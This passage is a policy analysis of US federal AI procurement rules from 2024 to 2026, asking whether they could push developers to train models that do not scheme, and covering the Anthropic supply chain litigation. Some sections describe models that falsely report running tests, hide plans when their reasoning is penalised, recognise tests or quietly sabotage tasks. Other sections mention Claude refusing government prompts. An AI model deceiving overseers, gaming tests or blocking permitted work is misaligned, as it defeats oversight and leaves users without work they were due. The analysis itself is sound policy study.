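The White House presented the 2025 memos as a way to speed up adoption. In its announcement (White House, 2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed slow progress on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* nevertheless finds the new guidance on AI use similar to the old. That is a fair description of the rules on testing and protecting government data, but the purchasing memos changed more, because OMB removed both the general duty to document training and the rule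 on filtering.

The current memos restrict which data a vendor may train on, discourage training on test answers and allow agencies to set standards that a vendor may have to train a model to meet. These provisions govern training only in the broad sense in which almost any demanding customer governs it. A developer can satisfy them with very different data, graders and methods, including ones that make scheming more likely.

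OMB's approach to purchasing also supports the narrower reading. M-25-22 strongly encourages agencies to describe the outcomes they need and warns against "overly-limiting requirements". The 2024 purchasing memo gave similar advice, so the preference for outcomes predates Trump's second term. Neither memo forbids an agency from adding a term about training, but M-25-22 gives a contracting officer little reason to try. OMB's later memo on unbiased AI, M-26-04, and GSA's 2026 contract clause add further requirements.

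Agencies had to publish plans for complying with the memos on AI use. The Small Business Administration, for example, posted its *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024). Such plans are unlikely to show changes in a developer's methods, because they explain how an agency will manage its own AI. Better evidence would be a contract with a term about training, followed by a change in how the developer trained its next model.

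The 2024 purchasing memo had little chance to change how frontier models were trained, because its filtering and documentation rules covered ordinary new solicitations for only 11 days. Any effect would probably have required an agency to adopt the terms early or a developer to change its methods in anticipation.

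## What does the 2025 order on unbiased AI require of a model's makers?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on July 23, 2025, three months after OMB replaced the Biden-era memos. The order directs federal agencies to buy only large language models with a particular disposition, or standing tendency to behave in a certain way. The Star's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government encourages tech giants* (2025), an Associated Press report, describes it as the first explicit US government attempt to shape the ideological behaviour of AI. That makes it the closest US precedent for a rule that agencies buy only models that do not scheme. The order has had little visible effect on training so far, and a developer can satisfy much of it with documents.

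### Two principles and a wide exception

The order opens by calling "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) a threat to reliable AI. Its main example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers. The order blames these changes on how the developer trained the model. It does not name the model, but The Star traces much of the anger behind the order to a Google tool from February 2024. Google said the tool had overcorrected for a tendency to favour lighter-skinned people.

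Section 3 of the order, in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), limits agencies to models "developed in accordance with" two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

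The order's principles mostly describe a model's answers, although the phrase "developed in accordance with" suggests requirements for how the model is built. Only the ban on intentional slant concerns what the developer does, and developers can get around it through disclosure. A vendor can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing the model's specifications, evaluations or system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation). Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, told the AP that the order "doesn't even prohibit an ideological agenda" as long as the developer discloses it. He overstates the point slightly, because the requirement that the model be a neutral tool has no exception for disclosed slant.

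The order leaves the choice of data, graders and training methods to the vendor. It requires OMB to allow for technical limitations and avoid "over-prescription". It also requires the vendor to pay the cost of taking the model out of service if an agency terminates the contract because the vendor broke its terms and failed to fix the problem in a reasonable time.

### What M-26-04 asks for

OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued the guidance on December 11, 2025, three weeks after the 120-day deadline. The memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04; Vought, 2025), repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI".

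The OMB memo applies to any large language model that an agency buys, however the agency plans to use it. Agencies must include terms on the two principles in every new solicitation or order. The memo exempts national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to apply the rules there too. It also exempts models under free open-source licences and AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration. Image generators feature most in the executive order's complaints, but agencies need only use the guidance for them "where practicable". Agencies must, however, ask about language models inside other software, which M-25-22 often leaves out.

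For each purchase, an agency must request at least four things from the vendor: an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. The cards often summarise how the developer trained the model, but the memo sets no minimum level of detail, so a short paragraph about "publicly available data" would probably be enough. *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that many developers already publish some of this information.

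An agency may ask for more if its planned use justifies it. The list of enhanced disclosures begins with "Pre-Training and Post-Training Activities", which looks promising for anyone interested in training. The items under that heading are:

- steps that affect whether the model's answers are factual
- system prompts
- the kinds of output that filters block
- red-teaming for bias
- any training outside the United States
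- changes made to comply with another government's regulations

Only the first item on the list is directly about how the developer influenced the model's answers during training. The rest covers bias tests and their methods, benchmark scores for honesty and accuracy, controls for the customer, and changes made by vendors that did not develop the model.

Agencies should, where practicable, avoid demanding "sensitive technical data, such as specific model weights". Going without the weights matters little to a buyer, since a contracting officer could not tell from billions of numbers whether a model is neutral. But a developer could plausibly claim that its training tasks and graders are also sensitive technical data, and those records would help explain how a model came to deceive.

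Under the memo, agencies should also take into account that a reseller can supply only what the developer is willing to share. The memo places no duty on the developer.

Agencies should then identify the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. As written, this passage refers to the two lists of disclosures, not to the principles themselves, so a vendor's payment depends most clearly on whether it provides those documents. Crowell & Moring warns that a vendor that fails to meet a material term could also be liable under the False Claims Act, which penalises knowingly false claims for government money.

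Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. The memo expires on December 11, 2027, unless OMB extends it, so a developer planning a new model in late 2026 may not know whether the rules will still apply when the model is finished.

### How agencies carried it out

The Interior Department acted before the deadline. In a January 2026 memo, *Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, McInerny and Brandon (2026) instructed contracting officers to get enough information to judge compliance and to put the principles into contracts. They added little about how to do either. The housing department, HUD, issued its own instruction on buying AI under M-26-04.

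The Energy Department went much further about eight weeks after the deadline. Its May 8 letter to contracting officers, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), includes a clause for them to insert in contracts. The clause requires the contractor to ensure that the model's default answers do not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint. This is stricter than the order's ban on intentional slant, because a developer could violate the clause by accident.

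Several of the clause's terms could affect how a model is trained. The contractor warrants that it developed the system with reasonable processes for promoting factual answers, including "curated data sources". If the government reports repeated inaccuracies, the contractor must correct them at its own expense, and the clause lists "additional training or tuning" as one way to do so. The contractor must also give advance notice of material changes to training data sources that are likely to affect accuracy, neutrality or safety, as far as it knows of the changes and can disclose them. It must recheck the system's compliance every year.

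The clause makes both the principles and the disclosures conditions of payment, which closes the gap in OMB's wording. If the contractor misses the deadline for fixing a violation, the department can withhold payment, switch off features, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or terminate. The clause does not mention the decommissioning costs that the order called for vendors to pay.

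The clause is detailed but barely addresses how the developer trained the model. A paragraph titled "Pre- and post-training information" calls for system prompts, safety policies, red-teaming before release and monitoring afterwards, but nothing about training itself. The wording on bias tests is also confused, since "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites" leaves it unclear who writes the tests.

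The clause applies to subcontractors at every tier, but the letter covers only purchases in which AI is a predominant function. It excludes management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories, because the department had not worked out how to apply the rules to research.

The Pentagon issued its guidance on October 20, 2026, more than seven months after OMB's deadline. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that John Tenaglia, a senior contracting official, calls compliance mandatory in the memo and provides three templates. The office that needs the AI uses the first to choose which disclosures to request. The other two supply wording for the solicitation and the contract. Military components may adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase, so the Army and the Navy could make quite different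 requests of a developer.

### Has any developer changed its training?

Evidence that the order changed any developer's training is hard to find. The day after Trump signed it, OpenAI said it was waiting for more detailed guidance but believed its work on objectivity already made ChatGPT consistent with the order.

OpenAI and Anthropic published tests for political bias that autumn. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from different political angles. A grading model scores the answers for five kinds of bias, such as presenting political opinions as the tested model's own or covering only one side. OpenAI found about 30 percent less bias in its GPT-5 models than in earlier ones. The post presents the test as the product of months of work and does not mention the order.

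Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) appeared a month later and doesn't mention the order either. It describes using reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit chosen traits, such as discussing politics without revealing a liberal or conservative leaning. This is training for neutrality, but Anthropic had been doing it since early 2024, well before the order. Roytburg's *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating* (2025) placed the announcement in the context of the administration's campaign against "woke AI". Fortune, which published the article, later corrected its account of when and why the training began.

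The order may still have influenced what the companies chose to publish. Anthropic had also recently added instructions on even-handedness to Claude's system prompt, an easy change that one would expect from a company under political pressure. But neither company gave the order as a reason, and both had commercial reasons to reassure users across the political spectrum.

Documentation has not clearly improved either. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, reports that xAI's model card for Grok 4 acknowledged political bias but gave little detail on what the company had done about it. The card for Grok 4.1, updated by March 2026, did not contain the word "bias". The Brennan Center's *How Trump’s AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) had suggested that companies might promote their models as neutral while leaving their development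 methods largely unchanged. The public record fits that prediction better than it fits a change in training.

### Criticisms and replies

Critics say nobody can tell what the principles require. In August 2026, the privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other organisations urged GSA to remove them from its draft AI clause because terms such as "objectivity" had no definition or agreed measure. Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also objected to parts of the draft. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists the principles among the industry's main complaints.

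Chilson replies that the order is "pretty light touch" and should not be hard to follow. The latitude it gives vendors reduces their costs but doesn't make the standard clearer. Assessments of Grok, for example, differ with the criteria used. Grok 4 scored 96 percent for even-handedness on Anthropic's test, slightly above Anthropic's own models. Hickok's organisation and others nevertheless told OMB that Grok was "neither objective nor neutral", citing conspiratorial claims about South Africa and Holocaust denial talking points. Anthropic's test compares how a model treats opposing political requests, so a model could do well on it and still make false claims about history.

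Hickok mainly objects that vendors evaluate their own models. M-26-04 relies on vendors' documents and benchmark scores, and does not repeat M-25-22's call for independent evaluation. But it supplements M-25-22, so agencies must still test products where practicable, and the Energy Department's letter requires validation before a system goes into use. However, the government had admitted that the models on its shared platform, USAi, had no "guardrails beyond those provided by our model providers". Hickok also objects that complaints about bad answers usually go to the vendor. M-26-04 partly addresses this by requiring agencies to set up a reporting process for their own staff, though it does not specify who must investigate.

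Critics also worry that the order puts pressure on lawful expression. The Brennan Center argues that companies could block sensitive topics or train models on slanted material to please the administration, and that these changes would also affect the chatbots the public uses. Senator Edward Markey called the order unconstitutional and urged AI companies to fight it. Chilson counters that the order neither requires nor forbids any particular output. That is true of its operative terms, but the order names only one side's ideas as examples of bias, and a company worried about losing contracts will notice that. The constitutional question depends on how free-speech protections limit government purchasing.

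The risk to public chatbots depends on how a company complies. Anthropic found that system prompts can substantially change a model's answers, and a developer can write a separate prompt for government users in an afternoon. Retraining would affect more customers, but few vendors would choose it if a prompt were enough.

Hickok calls the treatment of existing contracts a "massive loophole". Agencies should add the new terms "to the extent practicable", but need not do so until they extend a contract. xAI's 18-month deal, signed in September 2025 at 42 cents per agency, could run until about March 2027 without them. An agency cannot impose new terms on its own, but it could have offered something in return for them, or stopped using a model it thought unsuitable. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told senators that the repercussions for selling an untruthful model were "pretty harsh".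 By late March 2026, according to Hickok, the administration had imposed none and was expanding its use of Grok.

### From "neutral" to "does not scheme"

"Does not scheme" would be a better contract term than "neutral" in one respect. Its meaning should not change with each administration, because hardly anyone wants a scheming model. People disagree about what neutrality requires, and Anthropic concedes that political bias has no agreed definition. A contract would still need to settle borderline cases. For example, a model that claims to have checked a document it only skimmed might be scheming, or training might simply have taught it to sound thorough.

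Scheming is much harder to measure than political slant, because a scheming model's answers may look exactly like an honest model's, especially when the model recognises a test. Political slant shows in the answers themselves. A tester can ask a model to defend each party's healthcare policy and compare the two essays, and graders mostly agree on the result. In Anthropic's checks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on even-handedness 92 percent of the time. OpenAI also applied its grader to a sample of real conversations and estimated that under 0.01 percent of answers showed signs of political bias.

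A rule against scheming that copied the order's ban on intentional slant would achieve almost nothing, because developers do not set out to make models that scheme. A useful rule would have to cover problems the developer failed to look for as well as those it intended. The Energy Department's clause is a better template because it applies to systematic bias whatever the cause.

A clause on scheming would need a more careful remedy. Retraining a model to remove a political slant is fairly safe because the buyer can see whether the slant has gone, but penalising a model for each lie it is caught in could teach it to hide its lies better. The clause should therefore require the developer to find out which training tasks or rewards encouraged the deception before it trains the behaviour away.

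Disclosing a political lean is also more useful than disclosing that a model might scheme. An official can allow for a known lean when reading an answer, but may be unable to tell when a model is scheming, and the developer may not know either. Disclosure about how the model was trained would be more useful than a statement about the finished model, because an agency could limit the model's access to sensitive systems if the developer's methods looked poor.

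Agencies may already be able to ask for some of this under M-26-04. The truth-seeking principle requires truthful answers to factual questions, so a model violates it by answering yes to "Did you run the tests?" when it did not, whatever the reason. The enhanced disclosures include honesty benchmark scores and training steps that affect whether answers are factual, so an agency could reasonably ask how the developer tests for false reports and whether any training task rewarded them. The principle would not cover a model that quietly sabotages a task and is never asked about it.

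## What does the 2026 GSA contract clause say about training?

The General Services Administration's clause on large language models, numbered 552.239-7001, requires a contractor to use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" its model to answer factual questions accurately and objectively. GSA published drafts in March and June 2026 and issued the final text on September 28. It leaves the training method to the contractor. If the contractor is a reseller, the duty may not extend to the company that trained the model.

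### How the duty changed

The March 6 draft followed the government's break with Anthropic, as Burr & Forman note. It required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that an AI system was "developed and monitored" under the unbiased AI principles from Trump's 2025 order. GSA also wanted to stop AI systems from refusing government requests because of a company's discretionary policies. It mentioned retraining only to say that this did not "require retraining of the model or alteration of model weights".

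The June 17 draft went furthest on training. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, point out that GSA dropped the words "commercial efforts", so contractors had to "ensure" compliance. The draft also barred contractors from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model, including through training data selection or fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples).

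The June draft would also have required contractors to give 30 days' notice of any "training change" made to comply with a foreign government's rules, according to the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). The requirement would have applied to a developer that retrained a model to satisfy a European regulation.

GSA then cut the ban on partisan judgments, along with the list of methods. The final duty therefore contains the verb "train" but specifies no training decision. In the June version, the model "must acknowledge uncertainty", but the final version of the sentence, which Will quotes in full, grammatically puts that duty on the contractor. A strict contracting officer could argue that "reasonable efforts" does not qualify that duty.

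| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure the system follows the unbiased AI principles | "Ensure" that the model follows them | "Reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model for accuracy and objectivity |
| Training decisions named | None | Data selection and fine-tuning, as ways to embed bias | None |
| Companies behind the contractor | Contractor answers for every AI provider | Separate clauses for four roles, including developer | Flowdown to subcontractors that handle government data |
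| Suspension of use | Until performance issues are fixed | Until performance issues are fixed | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for decommissioning | No cap | Cap left for the contracting officer to fill in | 25 percent of the affected order |

### What "reasonable efforts" asks of a contractor

A company that promises reasonable efforts must work diligently toward a result but does not have to achieve it. In a dispute, an American court would usually ask what a sensible company in the same position would have done, given the cost and the state of the technology. Lawyers negotiate hard over "best", "reasonable" and "commercially reasonable" efforts, though courts often see little difference between them.

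Under the June draft, which required the model to be truthful, a contractor could have been in breach if its model invented a single court case in a legal memo. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association of federal contractors, objected that no available model is guaranteed to answer accurately. It asked for "commercially reasonable efforts", and GSA adopted a similar standard. An agency would now have to show that the contractor neglected some sensible precaution, such as testing for invented sources.

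That would be hard to show without the developer's records. Agencies can still request documentation and testing methods related to the unbiased AI principles, but the June draft exempted trade secrets from the documentation duty, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Developers would probably claim their training tasks and graders as trade secrets.

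The standard also depends heavily on common practice. A developer that does roughly what its competitors do has a good defence, so a careless company may breach the duty, but the most careful ones have little reason to try anything expensive. The standard could become more demanding if most developers began searching their training tasks for any that reward false reports, because a developer that had never looked would then struggle to call its efforts reasonable. Even then, the duty would cover this practice only because it makes factual answers more accurate, and would not cover a precaution against covert sabotage that left those answers unchanged.

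Reactions to the softer wording were mostly favourable. The headline of Will (2026), *'Hallelujah'*, comes from Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, who said the changes showed how "unworkable" the earlier requirement was. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an administration could still read the duty broadly to push a political agenda, though he saw less room for this than in the drafts.

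The industry's argument against naming training data was weaker than its argument against guaranteed accuracy. ACT's *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) contends that the June draft would have put almost every model in violation, because every developer intentionally chooses its training data. But the draft prohibited intentionally embedding partisan judgments, and a developer can choose data without doing that. ACT, which represents small technology companies, argued more convincingly that a company building on somebody else's model cannot audit how that model was trained.

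### When the contractor did not train the model

The final duty falls on the contractor. If the contractor is a reseller, its reasonable efforts would probably consist of choosing a model with good accuracy results, writing a suitable system prompt and passing complaints to the developer. These steps don't require the developer to change anything.

According to the Coalition, most contractors integrate or use models that other companies built. The major providers sell on standard terms that they do not renegotiate for each customer, and they do not sign individual attestations for their customers' government contracts.

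Commenters disagreed about who should carry the obligations instead. BSA, a software trade group, asked GSA to limit the clause to developers. Bruce Andrews, Nvidia's chief external affairs officer, took nearly the opposite position, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." The Professional Services Council, another contractors' association, said that flowdown was unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It also asked for a phased timetable (PSC 2026).

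GSA largely sided with Nvidia when it dropped the June draft's separate flowdown clause for developers and tied flowdown to the handling of government data. This makes sense for a clause mainly about data security, since a developer that never receives an agency's prompts can't leak them. But it is the wrong test for a rule about training, because the company that trained the model may not handle government data and so may not be covered.

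The contractor must still use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. According to Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it can show compliance through flowdowns, subcontractors' attestations and records of its own checks. An attestation could in principle cover training, but if it only repeated the clause, a developer would be attesting to little more than "reasonable efforts".

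To spare resellers the work, the Coalition suggested that GSA instead negotiate terms directly with frontier companies and publish a list of the ones it had accepted. This would also work better than flowdown for a condition on training, because GSA would be negotiating with the few companies able to carry it out.

### Open models

Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also objected in August that the June draft might exclude open-source AI, Will reports. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. GSA kept it but does not require contractors to pass its foreign-control requirements down to "fully open" models. A model qualifies only if its developer publishes the training code and datasets as well as the weights, so open-weight models do not qualify.

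The clause rewards openness about training only through an exemption from its rules on foreign control. A frontier developer is unlikely to seek the exemption, because an American company selling its own model would gain little from it and would have to publish its most valuable secrets to qualify.

### Tests, notices and penalties

The government's testing right is broader than the duty it supports. GSA reserved the right to run automated assessments for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". An agency could test for scheming under the last phrase without changing the clause.

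Both drafts let the government use its own benchmarks to test the AI system at any time, and the March draft required contractors to provide the tools for running them on the live system. Because the March draft also classed the benchmarks as government data, which contractors may not use for training, a developer could not legitimately train its model on the answers.

ACT complained that the June draft let the government keep its testing methods secret until it used the results to terminate a contract. The draft required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination, but set no minimum time for the fix. ACT proposed that GSA give contractors a fixed, general description of the tests when they sign. That seems a fair compromise, because a developer could prepare for the subject of a test without seeing the questions. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation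 made the more basic objection that nobody knows what "unsolicited ideological content" means.

The testing right has two weaknesses as a way to influence training. The March draft applied it to the system "as deployed and configured for government users", so a developer could pass by adjusting only the government's copy. A scheming model might also recognise the test. The drafts also required models to summarise their intermediate steps, including reasoning, for officials to review, but these summaries would not show whether the developer had scored the reasoning during training.

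The clause also requires contractors to tell the government within seven days about a material change to a model that increases biased output, weakens "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints", or makes answers less truthful. Both drafts required the notice to explain the change, its purpose and how the company had evaluated it. If a developer found that a retrained model's outputs more often described unfinished work as complete, the developer would plausibly have to report this.

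In the drafts, however, the seven days began when the contractor identified the change, which favours companies that don't check for changes. The rule also compares a model with its earlier version, so a model that has always deceived its users in the same way triggers no notice. The Coalition added that resellers often learn of changes only from a developer's release notes.

Agencies may get a chance to test a new model themselves before switching to it. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post about the final clause, describes the clause as combining notice of model changes with access to the successor model and tests run by the buyer. The March draft asked contractors to make a reasonable effort to provide 30 days of overlap for major versions and 15 for minor ones. An agency could use that time to ask both models the same questions.

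If the government dislikes what it finds, it can suspend use of the model at any time. Losing the government as a customer would matter far more to a developer than the financial penalty. When the government terminates an order for cause, the contractor owes at most 25 percent of the order's value for the cost of taking the model out of service, or $500,000 on a $2 million order. Some developers have charged agencies almost nothing. xAI agreed in 2025 to charge 42 cents per agency, which would put the cap at about 10 cents per agency.

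### Where the clause stands

In its June notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), GSA left open whether it would proceed by deviation, formal rulemaking or both. After receiving more than 75 comments, it chose to issue a class deviation first, adding the clause to an existing memo by Koses, its senior procurement executive, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (2026). Under the memo's general rules, the clause applies to new solicitations and contracts from its effective date, October 19, and contracting officers decide whether to add it to existing contracts.

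The clause would spread much faster through the Multiple Award Schedule. Pullin and colleagues expected GSA to add it to existing Schedule contracts through a mass modification, in which every supplier receives the same amendment. GSA scheduled the update for November 6, but it is unclear whether the update took effect that day.

Formal rulemaking does not appear to have begun. GSA had announced no dates for it by early October, and on November 27 Zava still described it as a future step. The wording on training could therefore change again.

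### A performance requirement that mentions training

Two developers could train their models in opposite ways and both satisfy the clause. One might penalise every suspicious line in a model's written reasoning, while the other ensured that the reasoning never affected the reward. The first method may teach a model to hide its plans, but if both models answered factual questions well, an agency would have no obvious grounds for complaint against either developer.

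In practice the clause is a performance requirement, though a contractor that tried sensibly and failed is not at fault. The government's tests measure answers, and good answers would give an agency no reason to ask about the training. The best argument for calling the clause a training requirement is that a duty of effort concerns the supplier's conduct, so a developer that trained its model carelessly and got good results by luck would technically be in breach.

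GSA could change this by stating what reasonable efforts include. For example, it could require developers to search their training tasks for any that reward false reports of completed work. The duty would also have to apply to developers that never handle government data.

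## What has the Pentagon asked of frontier developers?

The Pentagon has mainly asked AI developers for broad permission to use their models, while civilian agencies have mainly asked for accurate answers and documents. Since January 2026, Pentagon policy has required every contract for AI services to allow "any lawful use" of the model. That term governs how the military may use a model and does not regulate how the developer trains it. But when Anthropic refused the term, the government defended its response partly by pointing to what the company might train into future versions of Claude. A federal appeals court accepted this argument in September.

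### The 2025 agreements and Claude Gov

By July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Few of the terms are public, and Anthropic's agreement is the best documented because the company later sued. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a two-year agreement to "integrate and optimize AI capabilities" across the department. The order mentions no condition on how Anthropic trains its models.

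Defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. In March 2025, the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models dedicated to national security customers, which Anthropic supplies through other companies' platforms. The order compares Claude Gov with the commercial version of Claude, which has three layers of protection.

The first layer is alignment training, which makes the model follow human values and intentions more reliably. Its results are in the weights, so they are present wherever the model is deployed.

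The second is a set of real-time safeguards that watch for harmful activity and can sometimes step in. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records risk scores for prompts. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

The third is the usage policy, a list of things the customer agrees not to do. The Pentagon's version was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, but it always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce these bans and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

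Anthropic had therefore already weakened the two layers outside the weights for this buyer. The order does not explain how far Claude Gov's training differs from the commercial model's, but the choice of version mattered. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to make Claude usable for the CDC's work.

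### From a contract term to a blacklist

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told the company to remove every usage restriction and make Claude available to the military and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

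Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in emails to the Pentagon over the following months. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that in surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. He also thought that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. The refusal therefore rested on both the company's values and its own testing of Claude.

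Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy on January 9, 2026. His AI strategy memo required the "any lawful use" term in any department contract for AI services. On February 24 he met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. Otherwise he would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

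The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. On March 3 he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. The Pentagon then told its components to remove the company's products within 180 days.

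Talks continued anyway, and on March 4 Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, Michael had called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat" in the memo justifying the designation.

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also cited an occasion when the company's leadership had questioned a military use of Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that, according to media accounts in the court record, the questions concerned the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

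### Two statutes and two results

Anthropic had to bring challenges in two courts because Hegseth had invoked two statutes. The law firm Jones Walker explains that challenges to a designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 supply chain law, go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252, an older law specific to the Pentagon, before Judge Rita Lin in California, together with the February 27 orders.

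On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read the section as a law against covert acts, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly for months.

Lin's order also rejected the technical argument in Michael's memo. A deployed Claude model does not change, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. Anthropic must train a new model to change Claude's behaviour, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test that model before anyone uses it in operations. The government did not dispute this evidence and conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

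The government's fallback argument was that Anthropic might build something harmful into a later version. Lin answered that the Pentagon controls when it deploys a new version and had offered no evidence that its tests would miss such a change.

Lin also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and due process by giving the company no chance to respond first. Government lawyers conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a law firm's note, the lawyers had also told the court that the section 3252 designation did not stop contractors from using Claude for non-Pentagon work. Lin did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and wrote that it was free to choose its AI vendor.

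The appeals court ruled two to one against Anthropic on September 25. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate the design" so as to "deny" its function, among other harms. According to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, the majority read these words broadly. It took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow", so a vendor can do both with good intentions. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

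Training was central to this reasoning. The D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes how Anthropic trains Claude to follow a constitution, a document of general principles such as balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm. The majority noted that restrictions Anthropic had built into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing government users' tasks. Anthropic replied that it had no remote "kill switch". But the company shapes Claude's behaviour again whenever it trains a new version, and Bot Mutiny quotes the majority as writing that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber".

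The majority also found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because Anthropic supported AI regulation. It accepted Hegseth's decision to make a "clean break" instead of examining every use of Claude by every contractor. The majority wrote that the President and the Secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

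| | District court, August 27 | Appeals court, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Covert sabotage or subversion | Also open restrictions, whatever the motive |
| Future versions of Claude | The Pentagon can test each one and decide whether to deploy it | Anthropic's training shapes each one |
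| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential term |
| Result | For Anthropic on nearly every claim | Against Anthropic, 2–1 |

The rulings are compatible on the statutes. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. The two courts' accounts of why the government acted are much harder to reconcile.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Whitford (2026) reports that she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that the law covers only subversive acts carried out by deception, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to agree to the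 Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues in its petition that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) adds that the record of Congress's debates contradicts the majority's dictionary definitions.

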